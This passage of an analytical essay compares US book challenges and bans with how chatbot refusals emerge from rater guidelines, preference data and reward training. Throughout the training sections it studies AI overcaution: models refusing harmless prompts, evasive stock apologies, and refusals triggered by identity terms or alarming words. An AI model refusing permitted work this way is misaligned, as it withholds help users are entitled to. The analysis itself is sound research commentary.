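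### Who makes the challenges

The library association recorded 713 attempts at censorship in 2025. Of these, 487 targeted books, and the rest concerned things such as displays, events and library funding. The 487 attempts covered 4,235 different titles, an average of almost nine per attempt, or nearly 18 counting repeats. The association reports that 94 percent of the titles came from challengers who submitted lists, often of books they had not read.

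The number of attempts fell from 1,269 in 2022 to 821 in 2024 and 713 in 2025, yet the number of titles in 2025 was only five short of the record. Between 2001 and 2020, people challenged an average of 273 titles a year. A single list can now contain many times that number. DeGuzman (2026) reported in *Texas librarians hesitant to discuss books, order more, they say* that in August 2026 the lieutenant governor of Texas, Dan Patrick, urged schools to remove nearly 2,200 books on a list compiled by Recover America, a conservative Christian group. That list is about half as long as the association's list of titles for the whole country in 2025.

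Pressure groups, government officials and other decision makers began 92 percent of book challenges in 2025, up from 72 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2023, according to American Libraries' *ALA Releases State of America's Libraries 2026 Report* (2026). Parents began fewer than 3 percent in 2025. Sarah Lamdan, who directs the American Library Association's Office for Intellectual Freedom, concluded that concerned parents had not sparked the bans.

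Parents acting alone account for very few of the title challenges, but the published percentages don't rule out that they made about half of the attempts. The 92 percent is a share of the 8,596 title challenges, not of the 487 attempts, so a group that submits a list of 500 books counts 500 times as much as a father who complains about one. Parents made fewer than 3 percent of the title challenges, which could be as many as 257. If each parent objected to only one book, those 257 challenges would be about half of the 487 attempts.

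Pressure groups account for only 21 points of the 92 percent. Elected officials and government bodies account for 31, and the boards and administrators who run the libraries and schools account for 40. The association describes these decision makers as "swayed by" pressure groups. Some surely were, but an administrator who pulls books because a lawyer has warned about a new state law is responding to a different pressure, and the pie chart doesn't show the two separately.

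The bans are just as concentrated geographically. Texas and Florida had 95 percent of the bans that PEN America counted in 2025–26, which leaves about 600 for the rest of the country. Part of the Texas total may reflect better searching, though Senate Bill 13, which was new that year, is the more obvious reason for a rise. In the first half of 2026, 75 volunteers sent more than 900 Texas school districts records requests that covered even informal reviews and weeding logs, according to the Texas Freedom to Read Project's *News & Updates*. PEN America has named the project as a research partner.

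In *Most U.S. Book Bans Target Children's Literature Featuring Diverse Characters*, Langrock and Spoon summarise their study with Marcelo Goncalves and Jack LaViolette of the 2,532 bans in PEN America's data for 2021–22. Most bans occurred in counties with Republican majorities, but bans were more likely where that majority had shrunk over two decades than where it had grown. The bans had little effect on national book sales or Google searches. Spoon told the University of Colorado Boulder that they looked like "a politically motivated strategy" for rallying voters.

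That is plausible, though a pattern across counties can't show anyone's motives. Parents in a changing county might simply be more worried about what their children's school teaches. National sales are a poor measure of whether a ban worked, since a school board wants to keep a book from its own pupils and probably doesn't care whether people buy it elsewhere.

### What objectors say and what the books contain

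The library association's list of the most common reasons for challenges in 2025 begins with claims that a book is illegally obscene for minors, followed by objections to LGBTQ content, to books about race and social justice, and to political or religious views the challenger rejects. The association calls the obscenity claims false. American courts judge a work as a whole, so a serious novel with a few explicit pages seldom meets the legal test. But a mother who calls such a novel pornographic at a school board meeting probably isn't making a legal argument, and her description of those pages may be accurate.

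PEN America's staff, consultants and author volunteers reviewed the content of the 3,743 titles that schools banned in 2024–25. *Facts & Fiction* reports that 57 percent included non-sexual violence, 48 percent dealt with death or grief, and 36 percent had LGBTQ themes. Consensual sexual experiences appeared in 34 percent, but most of these took place "off the page", where the author implies them or fades to black. Ten percent of the titles, 377 books, described consensual sex on the page.

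PEN America concludes that calling the books pornography grossly misrepresents them. That must be right for many titles, since schools removed books such as *A Tour of Your Digestive System* and *Home Life in Ancient Egypt*. But the 10 percent figure understates how much an objector might reasonably call explicit, because it excludes sexual violence, which appeared in 19 percent of the titles. PEN America has good reasons for separating rape from sex, though a parent who objects to a graphic scene may object to both.

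*Facts & Fiction* also asserts that most of the banned books never mention sexual experiences, but the published figures don't show whether this is true. Consensual sex appeared in 34 percent of titles, sexual violence in 19 percent, and sex education and nudity in 8 percent each. These groups must overlap a good deal, but the share of books with at least one of them could be anywhere from 34 to 69 percent.

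Another problem with counting titles instead of bans is that a book that one district removed counts as much as *Sold*, Patricia McCormick's novel about a girl trafficked into a brothel, which had 25 removals in 2025–26. The most frequent targets are much more sexual than the average banned book. Nearly all of the library association's 11 most challenged titles of 2025 include sex scenes or sexual abuse, among them *Sold*, two fantasy romances by Sarah J. Maas and Anthony Burgess's *A Clockwork Orange*. Sexual content may well explain why certain books are targeted repeatedly, even if it can't explain the long lists of banned books.

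Those lists can also distort the share of books counted under each theme. In 2025, schools on US military bases removed almost 600 books, citing presidential orders on gender and diversity programmes. If each was a different title, this school system's decision accounted for nearly a sixth of the books in PEN America's analysis. The share of banned titles with LGBTQ characters rose from 25 to 39 percent in a year, and the share of nonfiction rose from 14 to 29 percent. These changes may reflect the choices of a few officials more than a shift among objectors generally.

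Many removals had no stated ground. PEN America found that only 4 percent of the bans in 2021–22 had followed the recommended procedures for reviewing a challenged book. When an administrator removes books in case a law applies, there is no complaint form recording the reason. Researchers can still code the books' themes, but those themes aren't necessarily what anyone objected to. The library association's 39 percent has the same limitation because it is based on who is in the books. A novel about a black family counts towards it even if the challenger complained only about swearing.

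### Compared with what?

PEN America reports that 57 percent of banned books contain violence, but it doesn't give the percentage for the collections those books came from. Without that comparison, a theme's share of banned books says little about whether objectors are targeting it. Adventure stories, war histories and most fantasy novels contain violence. If 57 percent of all books in school libraries do too, objectors are choosing without regard to violence, and if the figure were 80 percent, they would be choosing violent books less often than a random selection would.

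Comparing one year with the next avoids part of this difficulty, because a library's stock changes slowly. The jump in LGBTQ characters among removed books can't have come from a sudden change in what libraries own. Removals must have shifted towards books with such characters, whatever their share of the shelves.

The 2024 study by Goncalves, Langrock, LaViolette and Spoon in *PNAS Nexus* has a baseline for authors but not for themes. The researchers collected the self-described race and gender of about 1,100 authors whose books schools had banned. Authors of colour had written 39 percent of the banned books, though they make up only 10 percent of American authors.

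The 10 percent benchmark may be too low. The slides for *Quantifying the origins and impacts of book bans in U.S. public schools* (Spoon, Langrock and colleagues, 2023) cite a history of racial inequality in postwar fiction beside this comparison, and recent children's publishing looks different. Books with Asian representation rose from an estimated 2.9 percent of books for children and teenagers in 2002 to 11.7 percent in 2023, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Book bans, threats and cancellations*. School libraries also hold many older books, so the right figure for them is probably between 10 percent and the share in recent publishing. Authors of colour would still be overrepresented unless they had written about two in five of the books on the shelves, which is hard to believe.

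The researchers also sorted the books by the genres that readers assign to them on Goodreads. Children's books with diverse characters made up 37 percent, and nonfiction about social movements and historical figures made up 22 percent. Young adult queer romance, which dominates news coverage of book challenges, made up 10 percent.

These problems also affect any study that tests chatbots on challenged books. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026), a study of how models handle such titles, draws on the library association's lists. It avoids calling the books "banned" because a title can be listed after a challenge in one school district while remaining freely available everywhere else.

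### How the grounds have shifted

Sex was the leading complaint in the 1990s as well. The library association recorded more than 6,000 challenges in that decade. Challengers called the material sexually explicit in about a quarter of them and objected to offensive language in slightly fewer. In roughly one in eight, they said a book promoted the occult or Satanism, the complaint that made the Harry Potter novels frequent targets at the end of the decade. They objected to homosexuality in about one in twelve. Parents made around 60 percent of the challenges, usually over a book their own child had brought home.

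By 2025 the occult was no longer among the leading reasons the association listed for challenges, and LGBTQ content and race had moved up to just behind obscenity. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because the association gave counts for the 1990s but only a ranking for 2025. Still, witchcraft alarmed many more people in 1995 than it does now. If chatbot makers had inherited the objections in library records, it would matter a good deal which decade they came from.

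Szetela, Ji and Macy (2025) argue in *The polarization of literary censorship in the U.S* that objections in the 1950s, such as those to horror comics, had support from both parties and were based on claims of psychological harm to children, whereas activists now attack books for offending their political values. Conservatives object to books about gender and race, mostly in schools and libraries. Progressives have accused books of racism or insensitivity and have often put pressure on publishers. These complaints rarely appear in library records, because the publisher may withdraw or rewrite the book before a library can buy it. The library data therefore make objections to books look more one-sided than they are.

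The general public is less keen on removing books than activists are. Szetela and colleagues surveyed American adults, 832 of whom they could classify politically, and asked them to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Liberals, moderates and conservatives all disagreed that a public library should remove a children's book because it might upset some parents, with average ratings of −1.4, −0.9 and −0.4 respectively. All three groups also agreed that adults should not criticise a children's book they haven't read.

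Liberals and conservatives divided sharply over LGBTQ books. Conservatives tended to agree that such books harm children (0.8), and liberals disagreed strongly (−1.5). Szetela and colleagues write that both sides support censoring some children's books, though not the same ones. Their table gives weak support for the claim about liberals. On the closest question, whether publishers should discontinue a book accused of racism, sexism or homophobia, the liberal average was 0.09, too close to zero to count as support.

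### The challengers' case

Emily Knox, an information scientist, studied book challengers through their letters, speeches at public hearings and interviews for *Book Banning in 21st-Century America* (2015). Knox opposes removals but found that the challengers had a coherent view of reading. They believed that a book can change a child's character, and that a school or library that shelves a book gives it a kind of approval. They expected public institutions to help parents protect children, and felt let down when librarians defended the book instead.

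Opponents of book challenges share the first of these beliefs, so it is hard for them to dismiss. PEN America argues that novels about sexual violence can help young survivors, and that books about consent make young people safer. If reading can do that much good, some reading could presumably do harm, and it is fair to ask which books suit a child of eleven. The argument from age is strongest for adult books, which made up 20 percent of the titles banned in 2024–25. It is weaker for the 79 percent published for children and teenagers, although "young adult" covers readers from about twelve to eighteen, and a book for the oldest may not suit the youngest.

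Parental authority is a second argument. Parents decide what their children read at home, and many object to a school lending books they would not allow. Senate Bill 13 requires districts to let parents see the library catalogue and control which materials their own child can use, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Senate Bill 13 Requirements Related to School Library Materials* (2025). One reply is that this control makes removal unnecessary, because parents who can block a book for their own child don't need to block it for other children, whose parents have authority too.

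Pupils' access to books then depends heavily on the default. Cy-Fair, a Texas district with more than 114,000 pupils, puts over 10,000 books off limits unless parents opt in, according to the Texas Freedom to Read Project. Only about a tenth of pupils had wider access in 2025–26. It seems likelier that most of the other families never got round to filling in the form than that they all wanted the restrictions.

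The third argument is that a school library, unlike a bookshop, uses public money to buy a small selection of books for children who have to attend, so someone must choose which ones. Challengers argue that if a librarian may decline to buy a novel, an elected board should be able to decline to keep it. They add that a family that wants the book can still buy it or borrow it elsewhere.

The Supreme Court considered the removal of school library books in *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982). Members of the school board in Island Trees, on Long Island, had obtained a list of objectionable books at a conservative parents' conference. The board removed nine titles from school libraries, calling them, among other things, "just plain filthy". Steven Pico and several other students sued. Five of the nine justices sided with the students and let the case go to trial, but they could not agree on a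 reason. Justice William Brennan, writing for a plurality, wrote that a board may not remove library books just because it dislikes the ideas in them, but may remove books that are pervasively vulgar or educationally unsuitable. The dissenters thought that choosing books was part of a school's job, and pointed out that the students could find the same titles elsewhere.

Brennan's distinction gives school boards a motive to word their objections carefully. A board invites a lawsuit if it says it dislikes a book's view of race or homosexuality, but has a defence if it calls the same book vulgar. This may explain part of the gap between the ground usually stated and the contents of the books, whatever objectors sincerely believe.

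*Pico* was always a weak precedent, and it now has little force in Texas. In a May 2025 case about a public library in Llano County, the federal appeals court that covers the state ruled that readers cannot challenge a library's removal of books by claiming a right to receive information. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December.

### Books that never reach the shelf

Brennan's opinion applied only to removing books, not to buying them. The official records also leave out books that a library never bought, since nobody can challenge them there.

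Marjorie Fiske's *Book Selection and Censorship* (1959) is based on interviews with librarians and school administrators in California. Nearly two-thirds of the librarians who had a say in buying books recalled deciding against one because it or its author was controversial. Almost a fifth habitually avoided anything they thought might cause trouble. Often no one had complained, and the librarians were guessing what someone might say, much as California film studio staff had done with the film censors.

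Texas has since made the guessing more stressful. School boards must publish every proposed purchase for 30 days and then approve it in an open meeting, according to the Texas Library Association's *SB 13 School Library Acquisition Reconsideration Collection Development*. DeGuzman found school librarians afraid to buy new books and reluctant to recommend certain novels. Frank Strong, who teaches English in Austin, described typing his classroom library into a spreadsheet and wondering about each title, "Am I willing to lose my job over this particular book?" Some places now have official "do not buy" lists, which Kasey Meehan, who runs PEN America's freedom to read programme, counts among the pressures on school districts.

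Refusal training is more like this avoidance than like a book challenge. A company decides in advance what its chatbot should decline, partly by imagining complaints, and there is no form to file or meeting to attend. But outsiders can put the same question to a chatbot a thousand times and count the refusals. They can't test a librarian's ordering decisions that way, so Fiske had to rely on what people were willing to admit.

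A district that has stopped buying books that might be challenged will have fewer to ban the next year, so avoidance can make the official numbers look better. PEN America notes that districts copy one another's removals, and that many school libraries no longer have the most commonly banned books.

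## How rater guidelines and preference data produce refusals

Librarians seldom record why they passed over a book, but AI companies have published some of their instructions to raters, and Anthropic has released data that its raters produced. Researchers can use this material to trace how a social norm enters a chatbot and estimate how strongly the norm will affect its responses.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of writing. This collection includes sex scenes, slurs and recipes for explosives, along with objections to all of them, so the model picks up many conflicting norms. The company then uses its policy and rater guidelines to favour some of these norms over others, and raters use their own judgement where the wording is open to interpretation.

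Norms can come from the text, the policy, the guidelines or the raters. The reward model and the final training add no new norms, but they can distort existing ones. A reward model may penalise a word because it often appeared near content raters disliked, and the final training can turn a slight preference into almost uniform behaviour.

### What OpenAI told its raters in 2022

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the best-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and to rank four to nine model outputs for each request.

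OpenAI's guidelines for judging the finished models defined a harmless output as one that would not cause "physical, psychological, or social harm to people", damage property or the environment, or harm important institutions. Raters were to mark down abusive language, bias against a group, encouragement of illegal activity, and "sexual or violent content if it's not asked for".

That last clause sets the guidelines apart from the film industry's Production Code, which ruled out some subjects for every audience. A user who asked InstructGPT for a bloody fight scene could have one. For borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to ask which output they would rather receive from a "customer assistant" who was trying to help. That standard discourages swearing as bad service, whether or not it corrupts anyone.

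OpenAI had the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness. The model therefore usually did as users asked, even when the result could be harmful. Ouyang and colleagues planned to train refusals later and warned that models might "over-generalize and refuse innocuous instructions".

For a time OpenAI also asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful". It dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. Raters instead recorded whether an output contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected group, or was unsuitable for a customer assistant. Raters can answer these questions by reading only the output, but what a text depicts is a poor guide to whether it would help someone do damage. OpenAI used these labels to evaluate its models, not to train them.

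OpenAI also applied its own norms when it hired raters. It tested whether applicants flagged the same passages as "sensitive" as its researchers did, and aimed for about 75 percent agreement. Sensitive text meant anything likely to arouse strong negative feelings, including sexual, violent and political text. The raters' judgement therefore partly reflected the researchers' own, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

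### How evasive answers won at Anthropic

Anthropic gave its raters much more freedom, letting them decide for themselves what "harmful" meant in the hope that a variety of views would make up for the lack of rules. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. Crowdworkers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery or using toxic language. At each turn they chose the more harmful of two replies, and Anthropic trained its reward model to score the other one higher.

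One word therefore covered both hazardous and expressive content. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reproduces an instruction that combines them in the same way for a model acting as a rater. The model has to consider whether a response is "offensive or discriminatory", whether it aids "a dangerous or illegal act", and whether it gives sensitive advice carelessly, then give a single yes-or-no answer on whether the response is harmful. A reward model trained on such answers gets no label showing which objection applied.

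Anthropic also relied on a small group of crowdworkers. When the company picked out its most prolific workers, about 20 people had produced roughly 80 percent of the data. It chose whom to keep mainly by how well they wrote, without checking how they judged harm. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63 percent of the time, while random guessing would have produced 50 percent agreement.

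Training on the preference data made the model evasive. A reply such as "I can't answer that" gives no help with a crime and insults no one, so few replies can be rated more harmless. It is also easy to learn, because the model only has to recognise the kind of request. Bai and colleagues found that early versions gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

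They attributed this to how they had collected the data. Workers kept choosing the worse reply, so the conversations got worse, and the data contained few examples of a good answer to a bad request. The researchers wanted the model to behave more like a hostage negotiator, explaining what was wrong with a request and trying to talk the user out of it.

Later that year, Anthropic changed one instruction for the tests in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), telling workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The gap in harmlessness scores between a model trained only to be helpful and one also trained to be harmless became much smaller than in earlier tests. The researchers think the new instruction was the reason, though Anthropic had also switched to a different supplier of workers. If they are right, the workers' apparent prudishness came largely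 from Anthropic's earlier instructions.

### The audit of Anthropic's data

Other developers have used the data to train more than 200 models. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited the data, starting with what the workers had tried to provoke. The prompts fell into ten clusters, including racist language, theft, pranks, sexual content, violence and drugs. One cluster consisted of prompts too innocent to provoke anything. Training gave all the prompts equal weight, whether they asked about bestiality or what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

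The auditors then read a random tenth of the replies chosen as less harmful, 4,200 in all. Only 11.8 percent were acceptable: the model declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. In 44.5 percent, the model failed, for instance by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7 percent were harmful and were chosen only because the alternative was worse. The auditors labelled each reply once, so the exact shares depend on individual judgement, but no plausible relabelling would make most of the replies good refusals.

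To find out what a model learns from such data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models with little or no prior safety training, then tested them on XSTest, which mixes dangerous prompts with safe ones that only sound dangerous. The models refused almost nothing after training on the helpfulness data alone. After training on the full data, they refused 44 to 63 percent of the unsafe prompts and 16 to 34 percent of the safe ones.

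Some of these were hardly refusals, because the auditors searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear in apologies for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20 percent of one model's outputs after full training, compared with 0.1 percent after training on the helpfulness data alone. Nearly half of the preferred replies in the data were failures, so the models had probably learned to produce failures as well as refusals.

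The auditors also rewrote 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination with each of 50 identity terms. One model, GPT-2 Large, refused 92 percent of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88 percent of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 20 percent of those containing "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the workers' attempts to provoke harm, while "old" and "young" were more common in ordinary requests for help.

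When the auditors removed every prompt containing an identity term and retrained the models, GPT-2's refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts fell from 34 to 23 percent. A second model's rate fell from 26 to 21 percent, and the third's rose slightly. The filter also left fewer harmlessness examples, and refusals of unsafe prompts fell too, so the identity terms may not explain the whole drop.

A chatbot can learn to refuse harmless questions about black people from the way its preference data was collected. The workers behind this data tried to provoke the model into racist replies and picked out the replies that were racist. They objected to the insults, but the model learned to avoid naming the group. Its refusals resemble a school board's removal of novels about black people, but such an overlap between refused and challenged themes can arise by accident, without an inherited norm, outside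 pressure or any real harm behind it. The overlap is therefore weaker evidence for inheritance than it first appears.

### How training magnifies a majority

Two formulas are enough to show how a split among raters affects a chatbot's behaviour. Developers fit the reward model's scores, written r, so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

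Equal scores give a chance of one half, and the chance approaches one as the gap grows. To fit the scores, OpenAI minimised the average of −log σ(r_w − r_l), where w is the answer the rater preferred and l is the other. If raters choose A in 60 percent of comparisons, the average is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) is 0.6.

The final training raises the expected reward but charges a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. It looks for the probabilities π that maximise the average of

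r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the model gave answer y before this stage, π(y) is the probability afterwards, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best solution is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The reason is that the quantity to be maximised equals β · log Z minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and the right-hand side of this equation. That divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are identical.

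Suppose a request has two possible answers, a refusal and a full reply, and the model starts out refusing 5 percent of the time. If 60 percent of raters prefer the refusal, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5. With β = 0.1, the value in the audit's experiments, training multiplies the odds of a refusal by exp(ln 1.5/0.1) = 1.5^10, or about 57.7. The odds rise from 5:95 to about 3:1, so the model refuses about 75 percent of the time. If only 40 percent of raters prefer the refusal, training divides the odds by 57.7, and the refusal rate falls below 0.1 percent.

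| Raters who prefer the refusal | Final refusal rate with β = 1 | Final refusal rate with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.4% | 0.09% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 55% | 6.0% | 28% |
| 60% | 7.3% | 75% |
| 70% | 10.9% | 99.6% |

With β = 1 and a model that initially refused half the time, the final refusal rate would exactly match the share of raters who preferred refusal. With a small β, the majority's preference would decide nearly every response. OpenAI used β = 0.02 for InstructGPT, which in theory would turn a 55 percent majority for refusal into a refusal rate of about 99.9 percent.

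The example allows only two answers, whereas a real chatbot can hedge, help with part of a request or decline in many different ways. It also assumes that the reward model accurately reflects how raters split on this request. In practice, OpenAI usually paid one person to judge each comparison, so the reward model had to estimate the split from similar requests.

The largest assumption is that training continues until it reaches the best solution. Anthropic's penalty in 2022 was only 0.001, so small that even a 51 percent majority would make refusal almost certain. Bai and colleagues thought this penalty probably had little effect during most of the training, so their models presumably avoided such extremes because training stopped in time. The formula shows which way training pushes a model and where it would end up, but it doesn't predict how any particular chatbot will behave.

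In this calculation, the training text determines the starting refusal rate. If the model had started by refusing 20 percent of the time instead of 5, a 60 percent majority of raters would have raised the rate to 94 percent instead of 75. With a 70 percent majority, the rate would exceed 99 percent from either starting point. The training text therefore matters most where raters are closely divided.

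Anthropic recorded how strongly each rater preferred a reply, discarded the weakest preferences, and weighted the rest equally. A rater who found a joke unbearable therefore had no more influence than one who found it rather tasteless.

A minority's objection therefore tends to disappear unless someone writes it into the guidelines. Suppose 40 percent of raters would like the chatbot to decline jokes about religion. If raters use their own judgement, the chatbot will tell the jokes almost every time. If the guidelines call for a refusal and 90 percent of raters follow them, it will almost never tell one. The person who wrote that guideline has then outweighed the 60 percent of raters who didn't mind the jokes.

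This makes it harder for a chatbot to inherit the norms of people who challenge books. Even the conservatives in Szetela and colleagues' survey leaned against removing a children's book that might upset some parents. If raters have similar views, preference training would remove the challengers' position. That position could remain only through written rules, or if raters' views differ a good deal from the public's.

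### From raters' instincts to written rules

Constitutional AI was Anthropic's attempt to avoid relying on crowdworkers' judgements of harm. Researchers wrote 16 principles and had a model apply them in two stages. In the first, the model answered a provocative request, criticised its own answer, and rewrote it. One instruction was to look for anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model first named an app for doing so, then noted that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and finally advised against it. Anthropic then trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

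In the second stage, a model compared pairs of replies according to a randomly chosen principle, and its choices became the preference data for harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness. The researchers say they chose the principles in an ad hoc way and wanted a wider group to redevelop them. They thought "it's worth studying these bits carefully" because so few words now determined so much behaviour.

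The written principles still left much to interpretation. One favoured the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give, which doesn't settle whether such a person would tell a dirty joke. The model judging the replies has to interpret the principle, and its interpretation of "polite" comes mostly from its training text. Replacing the workers with a model therefore reduces the influence of the workers' norms but increases the influence of the norms in that text.

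The final chatbot was "virtually never evasive", but with too much training it became harsh or assured users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues also ran into the problem of magnified preferences. When the judging model reasoned step by step, it was usually almost certain of one answer, and chatbots trained on those judgements gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, so that even a certain judgement counted like a 60 percent majority, the same split as in the worked example.

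OpenAI later built written rules directly into the reward. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes how researchers break a policy into simple statements about an answer and use them to calculate a score. In a simplified example for a request the model should refuse, an answer gets seven points for a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. It loses a point for each fault, such as judgemental language, and gets the lowest score, one, if it contains forbidden content. Someone writing the rules who thinks chatbots preach too much can therefore lower the score for preaching without having to change raters' preferences.

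OpenAI then moved away from the choice between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method it introduced with GPT-5. Each category of request, such as illicit wrongdoing or erotic content, has a written specification of which outputs are safe. The reward for an answer is h × s, where h measures how helpful the answer is and s measures how well it follows the specification, both on a scale from zero to one.

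Dangerous instructions get zero reward, however helpful they are, because their safety score, s, is zero. Suppose a bare refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, while a refusal that explains the problem and suggests a lawful alternative scores 1 and 0.6. The rewards are 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to offer the alternative. Under the 2022 data, it would have been very hard for another response to score higher than the bare refusal.

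OpenAI also changed its written policy. The earlier version required the model to refuse anything that looked like a request for "advice or instructions" on wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so a user can get a general account of how car thieves work. The model should still decline if the user says they intend to blow up a building, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

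Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse in the older way. On about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT use, GPT-5's safety score was 9 percentage points higher for requests of unclear intent and 10 points higher for malicious ones. The two models differ in many other respects, so the researchers also trained two models that differed only in safety training. In that comparison, GPT-5's method improved safety on requests of unclear intent and made the model more helpful overall, but it did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing.

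OpenAI also had outside reviewers judge answers to 2,000 prompts without showing them its policy. They rated 90 percent of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85 percent of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56 percent of comparisons and o3 in 32 percent. This is a useful check on whether people outside the company share its idea of safety, but it covered only illicit behaviour. It left out erotica and offensive speech, where disagreement is more likely and the parallel with book challenges is closest.

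*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes how the move towards explanations and safer alternatives had become its own research field by 2026. The companies' general rules have grown too. OpenAI publishes a detailed Model Spec, and the new constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is far longer than the original 16 principles.

Longer rules can still leave room for interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another and gave them to 12 models. Over 70,000 of the requests produced substantial disagreement among the models. One request was for a thrilling story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. The 1954 comics code would have barred that story because it required good to triumph in every instance.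 Chatbot rules have to balance the writer's freedom against the characters' age and how glamorous the theft appears.

The researchers then gave the whole Model Spec to three models and asked them to judge whether answers from OpenAI's models complied with it. Any two judges agreed only about 70 percent of the time, often because they interpreted the same principle differently. In the sample of requests on which OpenAI's own models disagreed most, the judges found that all five models' answers broke the spec on 5.1 percent of requests, compared with 1.1 percent in a random sample. Zhang and colleagues traced many of these cases to principles that contradicted each other, so that no answer could satisfy the whole document. The models they tested are no longer current, but probably no rulebook can avoid the problem entirely.

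The move to written rules changes what evidence the inheritance claim needs. El Touny expected a model to mirror the outlook of the people who train it. In 2022 those people included a few dozen contractors with fairly loose instructions, but the people who write the rules now matter more than the raters do. This makes inheritance easier to test, because borrowed wording can reveal where a rule came from, as it did when the comics code copied phrases from the film code. It also makes convergence more plausible, because the rule writers work for companies that worry about lawsuits and headlines, which a contractor comparing two answers has less reason to consider.

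### Why chatbots refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal often comes from surface cues, which are harmless words or phrasings that were common in the harmful training examples. A rule against giving instructions for arson can therefore produce a chatbot that won't explain how to blow up a balloon.

Surface cues can also make a model too permissive. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 in two different ways for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It answered in full when the request was phrased as an engineering problem and refused when the request began "Tell me how to light". The older training had taught the model to judge the user's apparent intent, and it inferred that intent from the wording.

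Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, looked for the cause in the training examples. A typical refusal in these examples opens with a stock apology and then gives a reason. They made two versions of 256 such refusals, one with only the apology and one with only the reason, and trained copies of the same model on each version, along with 1,024 ordinary instructions. They then tested how often each copy answered safe prompts that sounded dangerous.

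With both the apology and the reason, the model Llama-3.1-8B answered 39 percent of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 48 percent with the apology alone and 71 percent with the reason alone. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2 percent on one test but rose from 2 to 6 percent on another. Reasons that named the specific danger worked better than vague ones, raising the share of safe prompts answered to 80 percent in one version and 66 percent in the other.

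The apology was only part of the problem. When Kim and Kim replaced it with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered 44 percent of the safe prompts. With fifteen differently worded apologies, it answered 55 percent, still fewer than with no apology at all. A fixed opening seems to teach the model to decide how to respond at the first word, based on any alarming term in the request. People who challenge long lists of books they haven't read also have little more than surface cues to judge by.

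In a further experiment, the researchers added the apology only to examples containing one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72 percent of harmless questions about shooting, down from 88 percent, and mostly kept answering questions on other topics. The result for "money" is less clear, because the model answered far fewer harmless questions about money whichever word the researchers chose. Each figure rests on 50 questions, so the smaller differences mean little.

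The experiments used small models trained on few safety examples, while the leading companies use far more data and several more stages of training. Even so, the results cast doubt on the old rule that a short apology should get the highest rating. That format makes refusals polite and easy to score, but it may also lead models to refuse requests that nobody meant to forbid.

Over-refusal is hard to fix just by adjusting how readily a model refuses. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues identified the internal patterns that accompany 11 kinds of refusal, from declining to help with crime to saying that a question is too vague. Strengthening any of these patterns made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. A company that responds to a scandal by making its chatbot refuse more readily should therefore expect it to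 refuse some harmless requests it used to answer, unless the company also trains it to distinguish them from harmful ones.

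## Disagreement among raters compared with the power of a single complaint

People who challenge books choose to do so, and organised groups and officials now account for most of the titles challenged. A library's complaint form collects only objections. Raters judge whatever appears on the screen, so a company or research team hears from people who are indifferent as well as from people who are appalled.

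### Who the raters are

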